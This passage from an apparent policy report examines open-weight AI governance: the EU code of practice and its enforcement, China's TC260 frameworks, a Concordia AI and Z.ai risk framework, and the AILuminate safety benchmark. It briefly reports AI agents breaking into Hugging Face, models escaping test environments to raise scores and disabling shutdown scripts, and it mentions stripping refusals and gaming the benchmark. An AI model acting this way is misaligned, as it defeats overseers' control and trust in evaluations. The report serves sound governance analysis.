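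Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, but this period begins only when the developer learns that its model was involved. A bank that suffers a breach may never find out which model the attacker used. Samwald and colleagues recognise that relevant information is often scattered or lost by the time a developer hears of an incident, and want developers to keep records beforehand. This helps only if the relevant records exist and the developer can get access to them.

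Hosting platforms could supply some of the missing information, but the code gives them no commitments of their own. Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and those who modify their models. The Partnership on AI, by comparison, gave hosting platforms primary responsibility for five of its 15 measures.

### Developers set their own limits inside a fixed one

The Act's compute threshold determines which developers have to manage systemic risk. But under the code, each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable and sets this out in a document called a Safety and Security Framework.

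The framework must divide each relevant risk into tiers and state which safeguards the developer will need at each tier. It must also explain how the tiers affect the decision on whether a risk is acceptable, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

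Suppose two developers have equally capable open-weight models, which can take over a small simulated network without help but not a large, well-designed one. If the first developer sets its limit for cyberattacks at taking over the small network and the second sets its limit at the large one, the first would have to add safeguards or withhold its weights, while the second could publish. The AI Office could object that the second developer's limit is unjustified, but the code contains no figure that would settle the dispute.

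CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide how much risk is acceptable but must define the risk tiers in advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) presents this commitment as a strength. A company that sets its limit before seeing the test results will find it harder to explain those results away. It can change the limit later, but it must give every update a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

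The code's flexibility makes developers' frameworks hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between companies. It also finds that evaluations have concentrated on ordinary public deployment and given less consistent attention to other settings that may change a model's risk, such as special access for trusted users. The same concern would apply to models that anyone can retrain.

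This arrangement combines the two opposing approaches from the earlier debate. Lawmakers set the threshold at which the rules apply, and developers write and revise the limits that matter for release. This avoids writing a test score into law that would soon be outdated. But it does not include the standard Seger and colleagues had hoped for, in which all sides agreed on when to release which parts of a model.

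### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, which came out alongside the code, someone who fine-tunes an open model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into training the original. This threshold makes it rare for modifiers to become providers.

Take a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure calculated earlier for Llama 3.1 405B:

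(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A modifier would have to train all 405 billion parameters on more than 5.2 trillion tokens to exceed the limit, according to the rule of thumb behind that figure. Few organisations could afford that. Training away the model's refusals takes far less computation. Training on ten million tokens of examples would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/500,000 of the limit.

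The original compute is sometimes secret. In that case, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, the modifier takes one-third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Modification must exceed |
|---|---|
| Trained with a known 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute unknown, poses systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

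A developer that keeps its model's compute secret can therefore lower the limit for everyone who builds on that model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would be about a quarter of what it is when the compute is known.

The one-third figure is a guide rather than an automatic test. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that it applies only to downstream modifiers. An original developer that keeps training its own model is still working on the same model. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

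The rule protects the thousands of people who adapt open models for ordinary purposes, as the Commission intended. It is nearly useless for finding dangerous modifications, because the alterations that matter most for misuse are among those that need the least compute. A person who publishes a version of a model without its refusals will almost never count as its provider under the Act. The original developer remains responsible and had to foresee the alteration before release, while the person who made or misused it is subject only to any other laws that apply.

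### Who signed and who refused

The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code, and expects this to mean less paperwork and more predictability for them. Other companies have to show that they comply by some other adequate means. Keeping to the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, even for signatories.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later shrank to 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai are not on the list.

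Of the eleven companies at the top of the open-weight ranking at the end of 2026, only Amazon has signed the code. Mistral and OpenAI, which are outside that group, have also signed, which shows that a company can publish weights and still join. But the developers of most of the strongest open models have not promised to follow the safety chapter, and the code's influence on them depends on the AI Act, the law behind it.

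Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, gave the company's reasons in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that other companies complained about the burden and asked for a delay, which the Commission refused. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration was also critical.

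The complaint that the code adds to the Act has some basis. The Act requires model evaluations, and its preamble allows the testing to be internal or independent. Under the code, models with systemic risk are normally expected to undergo independent external evaluation, though there are exceptions, such as for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed.

Companies do not have to sign the code. Samwald and colleagues also allow smaller companies to comply in simpler ways, and want regulators to recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety. This is a good but incomplete answer to the charge that the code is a law in disguise, because GovAI notes that the Commission also draws on the code when it assesses companies that did not sign. Meta, which did not sign, can use a different method but will probably have to explain why it is as good as the one in the code.

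### A faster route than formal standards

The code fills a gap under the Act until harmonised European standards are ready. Recognised European bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of AI standards by the end of April 2025. They still had not finished in November 2025.

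The code took just over nine months from its opening meeting to the final text. Comparing this with the time taken on the standards requested from CEN and CENELEC is somewhat unfair, because those standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, rather than general-purpose models. They have to suit many industries, and the national delegations that work on them must reach agreement. The code's chairs were writing for a much smaller group of companies, and much of the speed came from giving these 13 people the final say in disputes.

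The delay led the Commission to propose the digital omnibus in November 2025, a package of amendments that would postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal tied the new dates to the readiness of the standards. The final version moved most of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

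The omnibus did not postpone enforcement against the providers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers had a reason to delay another part of the Act because a standard was missing, but that reason did not apply to these providers, whose code was already finished. Avoiding that delay is probably the clearest practical advantage of the lighter process.

The amendments also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Act's prohibitions apply to open-source systems too. But the Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it, so the ban applies more clearly to a "nudifying" app than to downloadable weights that someone could use to build one.

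### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office worked with signatories informally and did not treat incomplete adherence as a breach. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out.

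Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. Meta's duties for Llama 3.1 405B are therefore not yet enforceable, and the model's weights will have been public for three years by the deadline.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices in response. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines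 and the removal of models from the market. The signatories also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

Open weights make part of that last problem easier, because the AI Office or any university can download the model and test it without the developer's permission. The AI Office would still need the developer's records to check how much compute went into training, which usually determines whether the safety duties apply.

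Removal from the market is a much weaker sanction for open models, because downloaded copies would keep running. Fines might deter a company with European revenue, but they matter less to one that gives its model away and has no business in Europe.

Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That would be a sensible use of a small team, but open models could easily get less attention as a result, because they usually trail the best closed models by a few months.

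Some politicians already consider enforcement too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, criticised it after AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. The case also exposed a gap in the Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release. The enforcement powers are only four months old, and no published figures show whether the code or its enforcement has reduced harm from any model, open or closed.

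### A code without a second version

The Commission still offers the July 2025 text, which appears not to have been revised. The Act leaves it to the AI Office to encourage a review "as appropriate". The third draft had included an appendix on how to review and update the code.

The interpretation of the code has changed. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on a single commitment, about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the existing wording and adds a checklist. Signatories also meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

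The taskforce is a much narrower group than the thousand or so participants who commented on the drafts. Civil society is represented instead in the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises on the whole Act and has no special role in the code. In November the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European branch as one of its two chairs.

The regular revision happens inside each company. A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Samwald and colleagues list serious incidents involving similar models and safeguards that have become less effective among the possible reasons. A signatory that releases open weights would therefore have to reconsider its limits early if it learned of a cheap new way to remove safeguards. But it would do so alone and only for its own models, and a competitor that had not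 signed could keep releasing weights under whatever limits it chose.

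## China's yearly safety framework and a developer's standard for open weights

None of the Chinese companies that lead the open-weight ranking has signed the EU code, but they have guidance from within China. China's cybersecurity standards committee has published a general AI safety framework every September since 2024. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework specifically for open-weight models. This framework goes further than the Partnership on AI's guidance or the EU code in explaining when a developer should withhold its weights.

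### Three editions in three Septembers

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The framework was meant to carry out the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote agreement on AI safety among governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals.

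TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, both during China's national cybersecurity week. Each came about a year after the previous version. By comparison, the Partnership on AI has apparently not revised its guidance since November 2024, and the EU code is still in its first version.

All three editions sort AI risks into types and match them with technical and organisational measures. Version 2.0 added recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a long appendix on AI agents and describes models that escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. This probably refers to the July intrusion at Hugging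 Face. If so, TC260 took account of a new kind of incident within about two months.

The schedule may be only a habit, however. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), gives no date for version 4.0 and names no event that would trigger an earlier revision.

### What TC260 says about open models

In version 3.0, TC260 criticizes the safeguards of both open and closed models. A closed model's developer designs its safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. People can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. TC260 also warns that attackers could alter a model's weights or hide a backdoor in them.

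TC260 grades a system's risk by factors such as its setting, its intelligence and how widely people use it. This method suits a finished product, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool. It is harder to apply to published weights, because the developer can test the model's abilities but doesn't know who will use it, for what, or how widely.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* from Concordia AI and Z.ai, TC260 has also advised model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. Concordia AI and Z.ai credit this advice to version 2.0 of TC260's framework but cite version 3.0, so it is unclear from their citation whether TC260 first gave the advice in 2025 or 2026. A list of prohibited uses would be as hard to enforce as the licences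 that the Partnership on AI recommends.

### A process guided by the state

TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Xinhua reports that TC260 brought in specialist bodies, research institutes and companies, and names two of the specialist bodies, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's own Data and Technology Support Centre. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, attributes version 2.0 to the Chinese government, working with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies.

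This is a multistakeholder process only in a weak sense, because companies and researchers help write the text but a government agency directs the work. Neither account mentions civil society groups among the drafters, although version 1.0 included civil organisations among the parties whose agreement TC260 wanted. The text also reflects government policy. For example, it lists foreign export controls that cut off chip and software supplies as a safety risk.

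A public authority also ran the European process, but outside experts wrote the code and published three drafts, so critics could object before the text was final. The Chinese announcements describe no such step.

The framework is guidance, not law, but it probably carries more weight with Chinese developers because the Cyberspace Administration, which was involved in it, also regulates AI services in China. No public data appears to show how many developers follow the framework or whether it has reduced any harm.

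### Six stages for open weights

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has eight authors, five from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. It draws on workshops in Paris and Shanghai and on comments from six readers, including Stephen Casper, lead author of the paper on unsolved technical problems. The two documents' agreement about weak safeguards is therefore not fully independent. The two organisations consulted others but did not share the drafting across the value chain.

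The framework adapts a more general one that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute. Many of the general framework's measures assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. Concordia AI and Z.ai went through its six stages, looked for places where that assumption fails and proposed alternatives:

1. **Risk identification.** List the ways in which open release makes misuse and accidents worse. In one example of an accident, a flaw in a popular model spreads to every product built on it, and the developer has no way to install a fix in all of them.
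2. **Risk thresholds.** Define "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions.
3. **Risk analysis.** Test the model against these lines before training, before release and afterwards.
4. **Risk evaluation.** Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how the developer may release it.
5. **Risk mitigation.** Reduce the risk, mainly through measures that take effect before release, and assess the model again.
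6. **Risk governance.** Assign responsibilities within the developer's organisation and to adapters, hosting platforms and application builders, much as the Partnership on AI did in its value-chain report.

Risk analysis starts with an estimate of the "safety gap", which is how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite research that found this gap grows with model size, so a developer's choice of size affects whether it can safely publish the weights later. Before release, testers should retrain or edit the model to get the most dangerous performance they can from it. After release, the developer can only look for indirect signs of trouble, such as patterns of abuse on similar closed models or altered copies on public platforms.

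The developer should also repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, training methods, architecture, agent abilities or form of release. A developer that has tested a model only for use on its own servers would therefore have to test it again before publishing the weights. This list of changes makes it clearer when to retest than a general promise to keep assessments up to date.

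The general framework relies on three measures for medium-risk models: checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and controlling where people deploy it. A developer loses all three when it publishes the weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore put most of the safety work before release, with filtering the training data as the leading option. They are less hopeful about "unlearning", or training a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge. In one study they cite, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated it.

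### Four dimensions of risk

The thresholds depend on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment (E)** is where and how people run the model, including the laws and oversight that apply there.
- **Threat source (T)** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless adapter or a fault in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability (C)** is what the model can do that makes the harm possible, once nothing restrains it.
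- **Societal resilience (R)** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Software repairs contribute to it, as do checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA and public education about fake media.

A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. A model that is unacceptable in a country with poor defences can therefore be acceptable in one with good defences, or become acceptable later if defences improve.

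Concordia AI and Z.ai divide threat sources into four kinds of actor. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully. Well-resourced actors have data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. A professional team can also remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to use, including ordinary users.

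But the largest models take so much computing power to run and retrain that, according to the framework, their misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The size of a stripped copy therefore partly determines how far it spreads. A criminal with little money could use one that runs on a rented server, but not one that needs a large cluster, unless someone else hosted it. An assessment should cover both the altered model and the cost of running it.

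### Why open weights cross a line earlier

Suppose a closed model and an open one get the same score on a test of hacking skills. The closed model is less useful for attacks than its score suggests, because its provider controls access. The open model has no such controls once its weights are public.

The open model therefore has a higher C in practice, because someone can extract abilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. Its E is worse because nobody oversees most of the machines it runs on, and its T is worse because every kind of actor gets access at once. With R unchanged, the open model reaches the threshold at a lower test score. Raman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and suggested a rough limit for weapons knowledge, about halfway to expert level. Concordia AI and Z.ai give no figure, but they add that the limit for open models could rise over time if the community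 gets better at finding threats.

One ambiguity could lead developers to count the same danger twice. Under the framework, they should measure what a model can do after deliberate retraining, and also use a lower threshold because people can retrain it. The lower threshold makes most sense for a score from the model as released. A score taken after a serious attempt at retraining already includes much of that danger, so its threshold doesn't need to be lowered as much.

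Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, made a related point at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. He warned that grading a model only by its current abilities can miss others that further training would bring out (Cui and Wang, 2026, *开源开放激发全球创新活力*).

### Green, yellow and red

| Zone | Release decision | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable | Publish the weights | Basic safety practices, documentation and attention to feedback after release. The risk must be acceptable for altered versions too. |
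| Yellow: tolerable with safeguards | Restrict the release or open it in stages | Safeguards from both the developer and hosting platforms. The developer might admit only vetted researchers, approve each download, or offer the model through its own servers while it considers publishing the weights. |
| Red: unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release | A new evaluation. If the developer discovers the danger after publishing the weights, other parties have to limit the damage. |

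The green zone excludes models that are safe only because they refuse dangerous requests, since altered versions would not refuse. If developers applied this rule strictly, some models they now routinely publish would probably move to the yellow zone.

Concordia AI and Z.ai set no time limit for the yellow zone, so a developer could keep a model there for a week or for years. The framework also does not specify how much evidence would justify a move to green. The Partnership on AI's advice on frontier models sets no time limit either.

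### One model, assessed twice

Better defences can change the result. Suppose a developer has a model that can read the public description of a new software flaw and write a program to exploit it. The model normally refuses to help attackers do this, but testers can remove the refusals cheaply. The main concern is hospitals, which often run old software and are slow to install fixes.

| | First assessment | One year later |
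|---|---|---|
| Capability: time to build an attack, safeguards removed | 2 days | 2 days |
| Threat source: who could use it | Anyone able to rent a server, once a skilled team shares an altered copy | The same |
| Environment: oversight of private copies | None | None |
| Resilience: time hospitals take to install a repair | 30 days | 1 day |
| Time during which the attack works | 28 days | None |
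| Zone | Yellow | Green |

At the first assessment, an attacker could exploit each new flaw for about four weeks, so the developer puts the model in the yellow zone and keeps the weights private. It lets hospital security teams use the model on the developer's servers to find weak points. Meanwhile, software suppliers set up automatic repairs. A year later, repairs usually arrive before attacks, so the developer moves the unchanged model to green and publishes the weights.

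A red line could lead to a different verdict. If the first tests had shown that an attacker could shut down hospitals across a whole region, the developer might have judged that outcome unacceptable and suspended the release. Better defences could still change the verdict later, but only by making the outcome unlikely, because the outcome itself would remain unacceptable.

The green verdict could also become outdated. Suppose someone builds better software around the same weights six months after release and cuts the time to build an attack from two days to 12 hours. Attackers would again have a 12-hour lead over the repairs. The developer could reclassify the model but could not take back the weights.

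### Limits that move, and what the framework leaves open

The framework's red lines are a fixed list of unacceptable outcomes, but the level of ability at which a model threatens to cause one of them can change. This is a useful compromise between the two sides of the debate over fixed limits, because a developer cannot dismiss a catastrophic outcome as a small addition to existing risk, and reviewers can still take better defences into account.

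However, Concordia AI and Z.ai give no formula for combining the four dimensions and recommend a "holistic judgment" instead. The hospital example is easy because it measures attack and defence in the same unit, days. Most cases have no common unit. A reviewer might have to weigh a model's knowledge of viruses against the quality of a country's DNA screening. Two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones, and the framework provides no way to tell which was wrong.

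The framework also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a developer cannot publish weights in just one country. In the hospital example, some countries might install repairs within a day while others still took a month. The release would be green for the first group and yellow for the second, but the developer has to make a single decision for both. A cautious developer would base its decision on the countries with the weakest defences, which could delay most releases for a long time. A developer that considered only its home market would pass the risk on to other countries. The framework does not specify which approach a developer should take, which is probably its most important gap.

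The list of risks in Concordia AI and Z.ai's standard leaves out loss of control, in which a model acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. The two organizations say they found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they take from the general framework do include loss of control. But leaving it off the list fits poorly with their argument that a release is irreversible. If a closed model starts to resist shutdown, its provider can stop serving it everywhere, while the developer of an open model with the same fault could only warn people. TC260 takes the risk more seriously. Version 3.0 of its framework makes preventing loss of control one of five principles and cites models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working.

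Z.ai also has a commercial interest in how strict the rules are. Its rules require the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring only for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Open models that match the best closed ones need standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and those well below need only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. Z.ai's models have so far trailed the best closed ones by several months in tests of cyberattack skills, so the company would seldom face its own heaviest requirements. This conflict of interest matters less because the red lines apply to every model.

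### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 comes closest to a practical test of the framework. The company said the model could help attackers as well as defenders, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through its own servers. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This sequence matches the yellow zone and shows that a leading Chinese developer was willing to delay publishing weights for safety reasons.

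This evidence is limited, however. The account in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is the developer's own, and it omits the partners' names, the length of each stage, the test findings and the zone in which Z.ai placed the model. The release also came about three months before the framework, so the release may have shaped the rules more than it tested them.

Later findings raise doubts about the decision to publish. The Z.ai model that the House chairs compared with Mythos Preview was probably GLM-5.3, since the comparison dates from September. If so, Z.ai published the weights of a model with abilities similar to those of a closed model whose developer had restricted access in April. Under the framework, open weights should cross a line earlier than closed ones. Z.ai would therefore need to show that defences had improved greatly in the intervening months, or that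 its own tests produced less alarming results. Both are possible, but the framework contains no evidence of either.

### The 18-point initiative from Wuzhen

In early November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a permanent organisation based in Beijing, issued an 18-point initiative on open AI. Its founders in 2022 were GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, two Chinese state internet bodies, Alibaba, Tencent, and the research institute Zhijiang Lab, according to the organisation's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, and the Zhejiang provincial government handles local arrangements, according to Xinhua's *China's World Internet Conference summit to focus on open-source AI* (2026).

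The initiative's title translates roughly as "Joining Hands to Build Global Open AI". Tang (2026), in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识*, lists the four aims under which the 18 points fall:

- promoting openness and development together;
- keeping AI safe and trustworthy;
- taking part in dialogue and governance;
- maintaining mutual benefit and inclusion.

The initiative covers more than open-source models. It treats openness as public infrastructure for AI development and as a starting point for governance, according to Chen (2026) in *乌镇新声*. Neither Tang nor Chen names signatories, a deadline or a body to check progress. The four aims are broad enough for a developer to support them without changing its plans for any model.

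Beijing News' *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* (2026) reports that the Chinese government had made a more specific request in July, when its plan for international AI cooperation called on countries to jointly write compliance rules and safety guidelines for open source. Such guidelines could eventually become a shared standard for releasing models.

About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions attended the summit, and ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries held their own meeting, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). Their attendance does not show that they agreed with the text, but the summit included developers who were missing from the Partnership on AI's working group, the Columbia convening and the Open Secure AI Alliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, took part in the main discussion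 of open models.

Some speakers were more specific than the initiative's four aims. Gao acknowledged that openness can increase some risks. He said DeepSeek was exploring a graded system for moderately limiting particular abilities of its open models, Chen reports. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, doubted that restricting openness alone would solve the problem. He called for better laws, industry rules and safety infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *乌镇峰会话“开源” 传递哪些声音* (2026). These views are compatible, since a developer could limit a model's most dangerous abilities while others strengthen the defences around it.

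Cui and Wang report that Wang Jian, the director of Zhijiang Lab, proposed separate norms for opening models, code and data, along with a global system for responding to safety risks. The separate norms resemble the standards Seger and colleagues recommended in 2023 for deciding which components of a model to release and when. Because Zhijiang Lab helped found the World Internet Conference, Wang Jian's proposal may have a better chance than most of shaping the conference's later work.

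## AILuminate, a safety benchmark graded against current open models

Concordia AI and Z.ai sort models into green, yellow and red zones but leave much of the sorting to judgment. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups, has tried to agree on a measurement. Its benchmark, AILuminate, uses a large set of prompts to check how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. MLCommons grades most systems by comparing them with small open-weight models, so the standard can become stricter as those models improve.

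### Who wrote the benchmark

MLCommons grew out of a 2018 project to compare the speed of AI hardware and now has more than 125 member organisations. In *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (2023), Google Research backed MLCommons' plan to have many parties choose safety tests together, and pointed out that most existing tests used public prompts, which might already be in a model's training data.

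Anyone can join the group that develops AILuminate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes eight workstreams led by volunteers. The group settled design questions, such as the list of hazards, by consensus, while contractors made most decisions about business and infrastructure. Participants therefore had more formal power than those who commented on the EU code, where the chairs had the final say. The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency, helped develop the benchmark.

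MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists the organisations whose staff have taken part, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, EleutherAI, RAND and many universities. Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Hugging Face are not on the list. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public comment period and that an international team wrote the rules to fit American cultural norms.

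### Versions since 2024

MLCommons released version 0.5 of the benchmark as a proof of concept in 2024. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), its developers found flaws that could have given users a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for the next version. Version 1.0 followed in December 2024. MLCommons added French in February 2025 (MLCommons, 2025), and in May it announced a trial in Chinese and a partnership to develop Hindi tests (MLCommons, 2025).

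In October 2025 MLCommons published a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It planned to finish the benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still offered the version 0.5 draft alongside version 1.0 of the safety test. By September the menu on its website also listed work on AI agents and on models that handle images.

This is faster than a formal ISO standard but less regular than TC260's yearly schedule. MLCommons promises to update the prompts "from time to time" but names no date or event that would require an update.

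### Twelve hazards and a hidden set of prompts

The safety test covers twelve hazards in three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters. These can be acceptable in some products and not in others.

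For most of the crimes, an answer is a violation if it enables, encourages or endorses the harm. A chatbot may describe a crime or repeat common knowledge that a search engine would also return, but it may not turn scattered public facts into a plan of action. Medical or legal advice with a disclaimer passes even if it is wrong, because nobody checks its accuracy.

Three outside suppliers wrote the 24,000 English prompts. MLCommons drew two sets from them at random, one for practice and one for official tests, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. It published a tenth of the practice set and keeps the official set secret. Half the prompts request something harmful outright, and the other half use a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None simulates an expert who keeps adapting the request until the model complies.

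AI models grade the answers, because people could not read 12,000 of them for every system. MLCommons uses several evaluator models so that no single company's model determines the result. To prepare these models, it hired people to label sample answers. Three people rated each answer, and the majority vote set its label.

An evaluator's verdict can be more or less certain. If it assigns a probability p to an answer being unsafe, the uncertainty of the verdict is its entropy:

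H = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

With natural logarithms, a confident verdict of p = 0.95 has an entropy of about 0.20, and an uncertain one of p = 0.6 has an entropy of about 0.67. Verdicts with low entropy are more likely to be right. MLCommons can set an entropy threshold to make an evaluator stricter or more lenient. It designed the jury mainly to avoid passing harmful answers, even though this causes more false alarms.

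MLCommons keeps secret which evaluators it uses and how it combines them. A developer with a copy of the combined evaluator could use it to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the product wasn't perfectly safe.

### How the grades work

An official test produces a score S, the percentage of answers that the evaluators mark as violations. MLCommons then divides it by the score of a reference system:

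S* = S (system tested) ÷ S (reference)

To build the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard. This guarantees that at least two such systems earn a grade of Good or better.

Ghosh and colleagues give the cut-offs in the second column below. The last two columns apply them to two imaginary references.

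| Grade | Cut-off | Score needed if the reference is 2% | Score needed if the reference is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 1% or less | 0.3% or less |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% | Between 0.3% and 0.9% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 3% to just under 6% | 0.9% to just under 1.8% |
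| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6% or more | 1.8% or more |

Suppose a chatbot gives 144 violating answers to the 12,000 official prompts, a score of 1.2%. Against a reference of 2%, its ratio is

1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6

and it earns a Good. Later, better small models come out and the reference falls to 0.6%. The ratio becomes

1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2.0

and the grade drops to Fair, although the chatbot still gives the same 144 violating answers. To get its Good back, the developer would have to bring the number down to 107 or fewer.

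Under a marginal-risk test, a moving baseline can let total risk grow. AILuminate's baseline should move toward greater safety, since a better small model makes the test harder for other systems. A developer whose chatbot is graded Fair also cannot easily argue that a safer one is beyond current technology, because two free models that run on modest hardware have done better.

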